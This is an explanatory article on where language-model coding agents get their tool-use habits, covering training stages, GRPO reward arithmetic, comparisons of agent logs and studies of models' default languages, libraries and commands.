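# Where language-model agents get their tool-use habits before reinforcement learning, and which of them last

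## How a language model is trained into a tool-using agent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To generate text, a computer samples one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that acts on part of the model's output, for example by running a line of text as a shell command, sending it to a search engine or using it to change a file. Coding agents, the best-known kind, first appeared around 2023 and came into widespread use in early 2025, according to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026).

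A tool-use habit is an agent's stable preference for one action when others would also work. For example, some agents tend to list the directory first, while others go straight to the file in the error message, search with `grep`, or read files from top to bottom. Training can produce these habits without anyone programming them in, and a working agent has been through several rounds of training on very different data.

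### The agent loop

The model only outputs text, so a second program, the harness, runs the tools it calls. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external execution system around the model, which determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when a run may stop.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. The tool list is structured text, and its entry for the shell tool gives a name, a one-line description and the arguments, which include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model then generates either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `cat README.md`.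 If it generates a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the full record of reasoning, calls and outputs is called a trajectory.

The model's input is one growing document. The file names returned by `ls` are added to it, and the model continues the text by writing the next command. Anything that taught the model what text tends to follow other text can therefore shape what the agent does next, including text by people who had never heard of agents. So can the prompt. Codex, for example, ships with instructions written for particular models. If those instructions include running the tests, the fact that the agent runs them isn't evidence of a habit.

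### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models from every training stage of its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

**Pretraining** comes first and is by far the largest stage. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% are web pages, 13.6% are academic PDFs and 6.89% (409 billion tokens) are code from GitHub. The model's only task is to predict each next token, and the training signal is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training doesn't check whether a command in a forum post worked. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no records of agents at work in the pretraining corpus of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It also notes that developers typically pretrain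 on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which are too short to hold a long working session.

**Mid-training** keeps the next-token prediction objective but changes the data. Olmo 3's mid-training runs for 100 billion tokens of selected material and deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning. Singhal and colleagues design their mix for coding agents, combining a large majority of natural software-engineering records with a small share of agent trajectories. In those trajectories, only the model's own turns count towards the training signal, so the model learns to issue commands but is not trained to predict the terminal's output. After this stage, the model still counts as a base model because it has been trained only on next-token prediction, although its data may contain a great deal of tool use.

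**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model to reproduce responses that somebody picked as worth copying. The training signal is again the probability of the next token. *Olmo 3*'s instruction data, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces in a table, has 227,579 tool-use examples among 2.1 million, or about 11%. Agents often train on whole trajectories, which another model, the teacher, usually wrote. The search agent in *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) learned from trajectories that open-source models had generated. Its developers filtered them by rejection sampling, which means generating many and discarding those that fail a check.

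Developers call this stage a cold start when it gives a model its first tool-using behaviour just before reinforcement learning. In *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains an agent that handles images, the cold start teaches the syntax and patterns of tool use and leaves strategy to reinforcement learning. *ImagineAgent* (2026), also on an image agent, reports that tool calls became steadily rarer during training when reinforcement learning was tried without a cold start. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the tools' outputs and the model's pretraining data. That explanation is a guess from preliminary experiments, but the decline itself shows that reinforcement learning can reduce tool use when the starting model is poor at it.

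A cold start is not strictly necessary. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from a base model. However, R1-Zero was trained for reasoning, which, unlike tool use, doesn't require the model to write calls in a format that a harness can parse.

**Reinforcement learning** trains the model on tasks instead of examples. The model attempts each task, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Olmo 3's tasks include programming problems with test cases, and instructions with explicit constraints, where a response scores 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, a second language model scores the responses instead. In tool-use training, the model works in environments that respond to its tool calls. *MidTool*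 (2026) runs the whole sequence at small scale, taking base models of 4 and 8 billion parameters through mid-training on tool-use data, then SFT on 100,000 tool-use examples, then reinforcement learning in 526 synthetic environments.

Training is outcome-only if it rewards only the final result. Real runs often reward other things too. R1-Zero's reward included a component for correct formatting, and *Thinking with Programming Vision* directly rewards the use of necessary tools. If an agent calls more tools after training that directly rewards necessary tool use, the increase is little evidence of how outcome-only training would have affected it.

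The order of stages also varies. Olmo 3 has a preference-tuning stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, which uses about 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse response, none of them from the tool-use set. The final model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) went through SFT on a few thousand cold-start examples, reinforcement learning, SFT on filtered samples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. Copied habits are therefore harder to distinguish from rewarded ones than the stage names suggest. For example, a student model trained on a teacher's trajectories may copy a habit that the teacher learned through reward.

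### Copying what is frequent, reinforcing what succeeds

*Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an older survey, divides the ways of teaching tool use into learning from demonstrations and learning from feedback. Pretraining, mid-training and SFT all count as learning from demonstrations, even though most pretraining text was not written to demonstrate anything to a machine.

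In next-token prediction, the model's loss at each position in a text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the actual next token based on the preceding text. Over many similar contexts, the total loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Suppose that in texts resembling the start of a debugging session, the next command is `grep` 70% of the time and `find` 30% of the time. The best possible predictor would assign them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 even if `find` located the bug twice as fast, because the loss does not depend on speed.

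Usefulness can still shape the training data indirectly, because people mostly write down commands that work and developers filter the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded agent trajectories that contained malformed calls or in which the agent repeatedly inspected the same files. But this type of filter keeps or drops whole trajectories, so the model also learns any harmless oddities in the successful ones.

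Outcome-only reinforcement learning, by contrast, takes success into account, but only for actions the model takes in its own attempts. If the model never runs a debugger during training, the training cannot directly reinforce debugger use, even if debuggers would help. It can still affect debugger use indirectly, because all actions share the same parameters and making one action more likely makes its alternatives less likely. Consistent with this, Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reinforcement learning "under certain conditions" turns success in one of several tries into success on the first try.

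A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and calculates an advantage for each. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

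Take five attempts at one bug, with a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests at the end and 0 if not. Two attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. Now look at single choices inside the attempts:

- All five began with `ls`. That call gets two pushes up of 1.22 and three pushes down of 0.82, which cancel. Its probability stays about where it was.
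- Both successes ran the tests before finishing, and so did one failure. The pushes on running the tests add up to about +1.63, so the model will do it more often.
- Both successes also happened to print the current folder with `pwd`, which helped nobody, and no failure did. This gets pushed up as well, by about 2.45.

The `pwd` result is an accident of a small group. Over thousands of groups such accidents should roughly average out, provided the step really has no bearing on success. The `ls` result is not an accident. As long as every attempt opens the same way, no group contains a comparison that could tell the algorithm whether opening differently would be better. (The cancellation is exact only if every attempt carries equal weight per token. The usual GRPO formula divides by the length of the attempt, which leaves a remainder when lengths differ.)

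The same arithmetic can leave a whole group of attempts with no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) points out that when every attempt earns the same reward, all advantages are zero, which happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) adds that learning stagnates when the attempts are too alike. Developers work around this. For their smaller reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem in advance and dropped every problem that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. This restores variety in the rewards but not in a choice like `ls`, which can be identical in all the attempts even when the rewards differ.

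GRPO's objective often also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. When the reference is the model from the start of reinforcement learning, the penalty helps preserve the habits that model already had.

### One bug, five choices

In an ordinary task, a user might ask an agent to fix `parse_date`, a function that fails on leap years. The agent might list the files with `ls`, search for the name with `grep -rn parse_date .`, edit the function, run the tests with `pytest` and save the result with `git commit`.

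An agent's habit of starting by listing the files could have come from pretraining, because tutorials and pasted terminal sessions on the web contain many `ls` commands. It could also have come from agent trajectories in mid-training or SFT, if the teacher models tended to start that way. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit, but only if some attempts skipped this step and did worse.

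The habit of searching for the function name could come from the same sources. A code repository shows where a function is and where other code calls it, but doesn't record anyone looking for it. Plain source code could therefore teach the model what to search for, but the model would have to learn the act of searching from shell commands in web text, from trajectories or from its own rewarded attempts. Other tools can do the same job as `grep`, and if they all find the function, outcome reward does little to favor one over another.

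When a model edits a file, the content of the edit and the form of the call come from different training data. Knowledge of how to handle leap years could come from code in pretraining, or from before-and-after versions of files in mid-training. The form of the call depends on the harness, which may offer a special editing tool with its own arguments. A model can read those arguments from the tool list in the prompt, but it more likely learns to use them fluently from trajectories in mid-training or SFT. Reinforcement learning could then have improved both, since a wrong fix or a garbled call earns no reward.

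A model can learn what test output looks like from build logs and how to run `pytest` from web documentation, but it also has to learn to run tests at the right moment, after its own edit. Singhal and colleagues list testing changes among the patterns that natural software records lack, so they include agent trajectories. Running tests is also the choice that reinforcement learning seems most likely to change substantially, because an agent that sees a failing test can repair its fix before the final scoring.

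Git, a version-control program, stores a history of saved changes, called commits, and mid-training data may include many such histories. They contain the changes and their messages but not the command `git commit`, which appears in tutorials, scripts and trajectories. How reinforcement learning affects the habit of committing depends on what the scorer checks. If it tests the files in the folder, whether or not they have been committed, then committing doesn't change the reward, and the habit could pass through training unchanged. If it checks only committed changes, an agent has to commit to succeed, and the habit will soon be close to universal.

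Each of the five choices therefore has at least three possible origins, and the finished agent's behaviour looks the same whichever is correct. Which of these choices did the model copy, and which of the copied ones does reinforcement learning leave unchanged?

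## What a tool-use habit is, and what would show that it was copied

An agent may run `grep` because it prefers it to other ways of searching, because it is following an instruction in its prompt, or because it has no other way to search. Only a preference is worth tracing back to training data, so a definition of habit must exclude the other two cases.

### Habits, skills, instructions and forced choices

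A tool-use habit is a stable preference, in a given kind of situation, for one action over others that would also let the agent finish the task. To look for one, a researcher fixes the harness, the prompt and the kind of situation, such as needing to find where a function is defined. The researcher then lists the actions that would work and counts how often the agent takes each. A behaviour's prevalence is the share of attempts in which it occurs. If an agent uses `grep` in 90 of 100 attempts and `find` in the other 10, and another 100 tasks give about the same split, the agent has a habit of using `grep`. The possible actions may differ in speed or risk, so a habit can be good or bad.

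A model can be able to use tools without being in the habit of using them. In *LOMEKWI*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models long-division problems and a set of tools with meaningless names. One of the tools returned the answer. Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, averaged 0.2 tool calls per problem and mostly did the division itself. When it was also told that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, it averaged 5.6 calls.

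Prompts can also change the whole order in which a model works. In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig (2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with two system prompts, the standing instructions that a harness puts before every request. With the prompt from Codex, the model read first and implemented once. With the prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. The model solved the tasks with both prompts.

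How a model uses tools also depends on the harness. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, found that Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the dedicated editing tool in a generic harness and 92.4% in Claude Code. Any claim about a habit therefore has to specify both the model and the harness.

If a harness offers `grep` as its only search tool, using `grep` instead of `find` isn't a habit, because `find` isn't available. Searching at all might still be a habit, since the agent could have listed the folders and read the likely files instead. Adding a second search tool and repeating the tasks would show whether the agent prefers `grep`.

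An agent may commit its changes out of habit or because the system prompt includes an instruction to do so. Removing the instruction shows which. If the commit rate drops from 100% to 5%, the instruction caused nearly all of the commits. If it stays at 90%, the agent has the habit and the instruction was mostly redundant.

The hardest case to classify is an agent that runs the tests first because doing so earns reward. If the agent could have fixed the bug without this step, then running the tests is a habit, and reward is its cause. But if a task hides information that only a test run reveals, the choice is forced for that task. The definition doesn't specify where a habit comes from, because that would settle by definition whether habits come from copying or from reward.

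### Reading habits from logs

nilenso's *Trajectory shapes*, an analysis on a software company's blog, compares Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks in real code repositories. The runs date from October 2025, so neither model is current. Each model attempted 730 tasks in the same harness, SWE-agent.

The classification uses fixed rules, with no language model, to label each step by its tool call, its file names, the first word of the command and simple signs of failure in the output. For example, `grep` and `rg` count as keyword searches, and a broad `pytest` command counts as a run of the test suite. The labels are grouped into larger categories such as reading, searching, reproducing the bug, editing, verifying and cleaning up. Because runs differ in length, nilenso rescales each one to run from 0 to 100% before averaging.

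| Measure, over 730 runs per model | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 77.5 | 59.5 |
| Point in the run where source edits start | 35% | 50% |
| Keyword searches (`grep` and similar) | 7,002 | 6,499 |
| Searches with `find` | 5,046 | 59 |
| Runs of a broad test suite | 5,942 | 585 |
| Git and housekeeping, share of steps | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Summary or documentation files created | 661 | 2 |

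Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 make their first edits at nearly the same point, around step 27 and step 30, if we multiply the figures in the second row by average run length (though multiplying averages is crude). nilenso concludes from that row that Sonnet 4.5 starts editing early, but its runs are also longer. The models differ more clearly in how much they verify afterwards. Sonnet 4.5 takes about three verification steps per edit, while GPT-5 takes about one for every three edits, and around 40% of GPT-5's runs contain no verification.

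Some of that gap could exist because Sonnet 4.5 follows SWE-agent's prompt more closely. The prompt includes instructions to write a script that reproduces the error, rerun it after the fix and think about edge cases. File names also affect the counts, because the rules count a reproduction script as verification if it has a name like `test_bug.py`. Sonnet 4.5 created 2,633 files with test-like names and GPT-5 created 18, so naming could have a large effect.

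Using git, writing summary documents and deleting files are better candidates for habits, because the steps in the prompt don't mention them. Sonnet 4.5's use of `find` is also a better candidate, because both models had the same shell. The table leaves out 2,748 searches by GPT-5 that ended in a shell error, but even if all of them used `find`, Sonnet 4.5 would still have used it much more.

About 20% of GPT-5's steps in SWE-agent failed, most notably because it called `apply_patch`, an editing tool from Codex that SWE-agent doesn't have. These calls don't strictly fit the definition of a habit, because a missing tool can't do the job, but they are hard to explain except as a preference carried over from another harness.

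These differences had little effect on success where both models submitted a solution. In nilenso's *Checking my model vibes against SWE-Bench Pro* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.5% of those 616 tasks and GPT-5 solved 42.5%, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was wider over all 730 runs, where Sonnet 4.5 solved 43.7% and GPT-5 solved 36.3%. The author does not expect these two models' behaviour to carry over cleanly to newer ones.

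Newer models do have stable patterns of their own. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built small coding tasks that let the agent choose whether to check an edit, how to recover from a temporary failure, and what to do when a specification and a test conflict. A classifier used the resulting trajectories to pick the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness, but it needed separate reference data for each harness.

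None of these logs shows where the patterns came from. nilenso credits reinforcement learning, but all the runs are by models that had already been through every stage of training.

### Four grades of evidence for imitation

**The pattern is in the training data.** This is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. Amplifying's *How AI coding agents choose your stack* reports that Opus 4.6 picked a JavaScript database library 29 times, choosing Drizzle every time and never its rival Prisma. It attributes this to what developers are writing about now, but notes that it hasn't measured the supposed loop from popularity to training data to recommendation. A large corpus contains `grep`, `find` and nearly every other command, so finding an agent's preferred command there proves little unless the command is about as common in similar contexts as it is in the agent's own use.

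A better case comes from a model whose agent training data is known. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared SWE-agent-LM-32B with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose trajectories it had trained on. The comparison used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of action frequencies match and 1 when they don't overlap. The divergence was 0.250 between student and teacher, 0.518 between models from different generations of one family, and 0.533 between runs of the same model in two harnesses. Both student and teacher were also unusually likely to run a test straight after creating a file. This looks like copying, but the evidence comes from one pair, without a second student trained on a different teacher.

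**The base model already shows the habit.** If a base model runs `ls` as its first command before any reinforcement learning, reward wasn't needed to create that habit. Tests of this kind, described in a later section, don't identify where the habit came from, because the base model may have trained on agent trajectories as well as web text. They also don't show that the habit lasted throughout training, since reinforcement learning could have removed it and a later round of SFT could have restored it.

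**Changing the data changes the habit.** A researcher trains two copies of a model on data that differ only in one pattern, such as whether sessions open with `ls` or `grep`. Both copies then get the same tasks in the same harness. A difference between them is causal evidence that the data can produce the habit. It doesn't show that a commercial model learned the habit from that kind of data, or that the difference would survive reinforcement learning. The change in data may also have affected the model's skill with the tool. A copy that has seen fewer `grep` sessions might avoid `grep` because it writes bad search patterns.

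**The habit persists where it earns no extra reward.** The relevant measure is selective advantage, which is how much more reward attempts with the behaviour earn than attempts without it. If 80% of a model's attempts include `git status` both before and after reinforcement learning, and those attempts earn no more than the rest, reward is a poor explanation for the habit.

It is hard to know that reward neither encouraged nor discouraged a habit. Sonnet 4.5's 661 documentation files don't help pass the benchmark's tests, but a grader in some part of training that Anthropic hasn't described may have rewarded written summaries. Reward can also strengthen a useless step by accident, like the `pwd` in the earlier GRPO example. And a habit's persistence is only evidence against reward as its cause. Linking the habit to copying requires testing the base model or changing the training data.

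### The convergence objection

Suppose a base model runs the tests after 30% of its edits, and the finished agent does so after 95%. The habit existed before reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that the finished agent inherited it. If testing helps the agent succeed, reinforcement learning might have pushed a model that started at 5% to the same 95%. On this view, training converges on whatever habits work, and the copied starting point affects only how long that takes.

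Convergence is most plausible for steps that clearly affect the outcome, such as testing, and least plausible where several actions work equally well. It also starts slowly when the action is rare. If an agent runs the tests in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of including one where it runs them, which reward could then reinforce.

Finished agents with nearly equal solve rates often work differently, which is evidence against their all converging on one best way of working. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness, used different models and had solve rates within one percentage point. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. In 58 pairs, the two agents differed on at least three measures. As a control, the researchers split each agent's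 own runs into halves, and the halves differed on three measures in only 0.78% of the splits.

That still doesn't show that the differences were copied. The models probably also differed in their reinforcement learning, and each developer's reward could have led to a different way of working. In the same logs, the share of file reads that used `sed -n`, a command for printing selected lines, rose from 6.9% with Opus 4.6 to 58.8% with Opus 4.7, though the harness was the same. The number of `sed` examples on the web is unlikely to have changed that much between the two releases, so a change in later training is a more likely cause.

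The direct test is to give copies of one model different starting habits and then train them all with the same reinforcement learning. Later sections cover such experiments.

### Relabelling tools to remove learned associations

A model that chooses a tool called `grep` may be responding to what the tool does or to its name, which the model has seen many times. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues kept familiar names out of their tests by giving every object a new random name in each episode.

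Their main test, Lomekwi, is a text game in which an agent has to open a set of locked doors. Examining a door yields a random key and a shard. The agent can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can combine the right two shards into a machine that produces the key for any door. A model that had read about Minecraft might expect to craft something if the objects had ordinary names, but that knowledge is of little use when the doors, keys, shards and machine are named with random letters.

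The game also keeps building optional, so it measures a choice as well as an ability. The chance of winning is

*S* = *C* × *R* × *E* + *G*

where *C* is the chance of holding the right shards, *R* the chance of building the machine once the agent holds them, *E* the chance of winning after building it, and *G* the chance of winning without it. *R* comes closest to a habit, as it is the prevalence of building among attempts where building was possible. It was lower for Claude Opus 4.8 than for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though building was the more efficient route in every version tested.

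Opus's results depended on the labels. With invented words such as "mifkand", it made up a fantasy game around them, including a hint that the environment had never given, and solved 24 of 40 episodes. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", it lost track of its objects and solved none. It did best with single letters, solving 26 and inventing no rules.

The same method could separate two explanations of a search habit. An experimenter could give an agent two search tools called `tool_k` and `tool_x`, with accurate descriptions, and swap the names at random. If the agent's preference for `grep` disappears, the preference depended on the name. If the agent still picks whichever tool does what `grep` does, it prefers the function. Neither result would show where the preference came from, because a model can learn a name's associations during pretraining or reinforcement learning, and relabelling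 removes both. Lomekwi has no version with meaningful names, so it doesn't measure how strong the removed associations were.

### System prompts as indirect evidence

Developers often write system-prompt instructions to suppress something their model does by default. Each instruction takes up space in every request, so its presence is some evidence that the behaviour was common enough to be a nuisance.

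Breunig compared the system prompts of six coding agents. The prompts for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI discourage unnecessary code comments, and several of the six urge the model to make tool calls in parallel. He attributes the models' excess comments to conversational comments in public code, and their tendency to call tools one at a time to training trajectories that mostly run in sequence. Both explanations are plausible, but he didn't test either against training data.

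Codex's prompt tells the model to edit with `apply_patch` and never to try `applypatch` or `apply-patch`. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* conjectures that an earlier harness used those names during reinforcement learning, since such specific errors are unlikely to come from pretraining. In the logs, GPT-5 kept calling `apply_patch` in a harness that didn't have it, which confirms that the model defaults to that tool but doesn't show why.

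A prompt line is also poor evidence of how common a behaviour is, and some lines reflect a product decision instead of correcting the model. In their prompts, OpenAI tells Codex not to add tests to a codebase that has none, while Google tells Gemini CLI to include tests with new features and fixes. The two companies may want different things. Many published prompts were also extracted from single sessions and may not match what other users get.

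Guessing a habit's source from the prompt can be misleading. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, though fantasy writing on the web would be an obvious guess. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses outside that personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's SFT data. This was a habit of wording rather than tool use, but a preference for a command could spread the same way.

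## Commands, git and code search learned from code and web text

An agent can only have copied a habit from pretraining if the training text contains something like it. Most model developers keep that text private, but BigCode, an open research collaboration run by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, released The Stack v2, the public code collection used to train its StarCoder2 models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the collection's sources and filters. The amounts it reports are a little dated, since *UltraData-Code* (2026) mentions a newer Stack v3, but they show which parts of programming work leave a written record.

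### What a code corpus records

The largest StarCoder2 model, with 15 billion parameters, trained on 913 billion unique tokens:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source files from repositories | 775.5 | 84.9% |
| Notebooks (documents that mix code and notes) | 32.7 | 3.6% |
| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| Issues | 11.1 | 1.2% |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 10.3 | 1.1% |
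| Software documentation | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| Scientific papers, mathematics, Wikipedia and other | 62.6 | 6.9% |

An issue is a bug report or request with the discussion under it. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project's main version.

Shell scripts make up 13.5 of the 1,923 gigabytes that Lozhkov and colleagues report for 32 popular languages in their corpus, or 0.7%. Markdown, the usual format for README files, takes up 244 gigabytes, more than any programming language. Since READMEs often explain how to install and test a project, many of the commands a model trains on are probably instructions for somebody else to follow. The corpus also has 2.8 million Makefiles and 1.9 million Dockerfiles, which list the commands for building a program or setting up a machine.

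The table has no row for terminal sessions, and the filters remove most of the ones saved in repositories. They keep a plain-text file only if its name contains "requirement" or is one of a few names such as `readme`, `notes` or `todo`, so they drop a session saved as `session.txt`. Terminal output pasted into issues remains, although the middle of any comment longer than 100 lines is removed. General web pages, which make up three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, must contain many more tutorials and pasted sessions, but we can't tell how many from the size of the web portion.

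Repetition of the training data matters as well as its size. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 409 billion tokens of GitHub code from a pool of 137 billion, so they used each file about three times on average.

Developers treat git history differently across corpora. *StarCoder* (2023), on BigCode's earlier model, describes training on commits formatted as old code, commit message, then new code. Programmers usually write the message last, but placing it before the new code makes it something like an instruction. An agent instead has to describe a change it has already made. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes holding commits back until a later phase of pretraining. The Stack v2 records a project's history mainly through its pull requests.

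### The missing middle of the work

Lozhkov and colleagues took only the latest commit on each repository's main branch, dropped pull requests that nobody had approved or merged, and shuffled each repository's files. These are sensible ways to collect good code, but they remove most evidence of how people wrote it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about repositories in general in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, saying that they contain the finished work but leave out the planning and debugging.

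Suppose a developer fixes a bug by searching the code six times, making two edits that fail, undoing both, running the tests four times, and then making and committing a third edit. Of these 16 actions, the repository keeps only the result of the third edit and the commit with its message. Neither shows that the developer searched before editing.

Pull requests in The Stack v2 are a partial exception, because they include review comments and the changes that followed, which can show a model how people revise work after criticism. Notebooks come even closer to a trajectory, because a block of code is followed by its actual output, and the corpus has 4.6 million notebooks in this form. But people can delete failed blocks before publishing. Stack Overflow is another partial exception, with many pairs of an error message and a fix. Some of those fixes work by switching off a security check, which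 the next section covers.

After `git clone`, READMEs usually tell the reader to enter the new folder and install the project's dependencies, and thousands of them do so in nearly the same words. This suggests that pretraining alone should make a base model fluent in standard commands as documentation writes them, with common options and placeholder-like arguments.

Models probably learn much weaker habits about how long to wait for a command. A tutorial puts `npm test` on the line below `npm install`, and the text looks the same whether the installation took two seconds or ten minutes. Interrupting a stuck program leaves at most a `^C` in a terminal log, and most logs never reach the training corpus, so a model has few examples from which to learn when a command has run too long and should be stopped.

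Base models should be better at responding to an error message than at backing out of a bad plan. A missing package produces a well-known error message, and the web is full of such messages with the solution underneath, so the model should handle this case well. An edit that was the wrong idea may produce no error. The developer notices, reverts the file and tries something else, but a corpus of finished code doesn't show these steps.

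These predictions are derived from the data. Later training can fill the gaps, and so can the harness. For example, if every shell call has a time limit, the agent doesn't need a habit of interrupting commands. A later section covers how fully trained agents actually wait and loop.

Zeng and colleagues tried to restore the missing steps. They had a language model invent a working history for each of about 300,000 GitHub repositories, in which an agent plans the project, reads related files and writes each file in turn. They then continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20 billion tokens, in versions that differed only in 12% of the data. That 12% was raw source code in one version and the invented histories in another.

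On APTBench, a test of agent-related skills for models without agent training, the version with histories scored 30.10 and the version with raw code 29.02. The version with histories was slightly better at tool calls (54.69 against 54.23) and slightly worse at locating the code behind an issue (23.67 against 24.03). The paper reports one score per version, and gaps this small could be due to chance. The invented histories are also much tidier than real work, because the researchers replaced whatever the simulated agent wrote with the real finished file, so every file comes out right the first time. The experiment therefore tests what a model gains from extra planning and reading, but doesn't test the effect of trying changes and undoing them.

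Other developers record the process as it happens. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) gives the example of CWM, a model trained on traces of running Python programs and on agents' interactions with repositories.

### Default languages, libraries and tools

If models copy what is common in their training data, they should overuse popular technology even where it fits badly. Twist, Harman and colleagues tested this on eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025). The models are all old now, and the researchers called them without a harness or system prompt, so the results apply to the code models write rather than the commands they run.

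To test which programming languages models choose, the researchers took six sets of programming problems, removed any problem that named a language, and asked each model to answer each remaining problem three times. Every model used Python for between 90% and 97% of the problems. The researchers then described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform, and had each model write the initial code 100 times. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust.

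When the models were also asked to rank the best languages for each project, their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of 40 cases. This is hard to explain if a model chooses a language by judging what suits the task. We would expect it from frequency matching, because articles comparing languages are a different kind of text from programs that solve problems, and different languages are common in each.

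But the frequency can't be Python's overall share of code. Python makes up about 10% of the code in the 32 languages that Lozhkov and colleagues list, roughly level with Java and JavaScript after they reduced the amount of those two. A model that reproduced these shares would write Python about one time in ten. Python may be much more common where a task in plain English is followed by a short program. The Stack v2's structured notebooks, for example, are all in Python. Twist and colleagues suggest that model developers oversample Python or encourage it after pretraining, but they couldn't check because developers rarely disclose their training data.

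In AixBench, one of the six problem sets, the tasks have Java solutions but their descriptions don't mention Java. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still used Java for 53.5% of them and Python for 38.8%. This supports the idea that context matters, since something in the wording was enough to shift the model from its default language.

The results for libraries are similar. On 525 Python tasks, all eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often. They used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which must have inflated such numbers, though other wordings gave similar preferences. Models used pandas, released in 2010, for 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a faster-growing alternative released in 2020. This fits the copying explanation, since people have had longer to write tutorials for the older library.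 But when the task was to start a web server, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the newer FastAPI more often than Flask (48% against 39%), while most of the other models nearly always chose Flask.

Newer agents often write custom code instead of picking a popular tool. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real repositories without naming any tool. Custom code was the most common answer overall and appeared in 12 of 20 categories. When asked to add feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), Claude Code built a small configuration system instead of recommending a commercial service.

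Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that Claude Fable chose custom code 21.4% of the time, up from 11% two model generations earlier, while the popular tools remained just as popular. Opus 4.8, which has the same training cutoff, chose custom code 20.5% of the time on the same prompts. Amplifying concludes that the rise is common to the generation, not specific to one model. That seems right, but two models of one generation may share both their pretraining data and their later training, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the rise.

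There is less evidence about shell commands. The clearest cases are the differences in the use of `sed -n` and `find` in the agent logs described earlier. Pretraining probably gives a model the commands it can produce easily, and something later determines which it uses most.

### How agents commit

Much of the research on agents' use of git relies on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Its curated part, described in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates these pull requests to between December 2024 and July 2025, when such agents were new. Nearly two thirds of them are by OpenAI's Codex.

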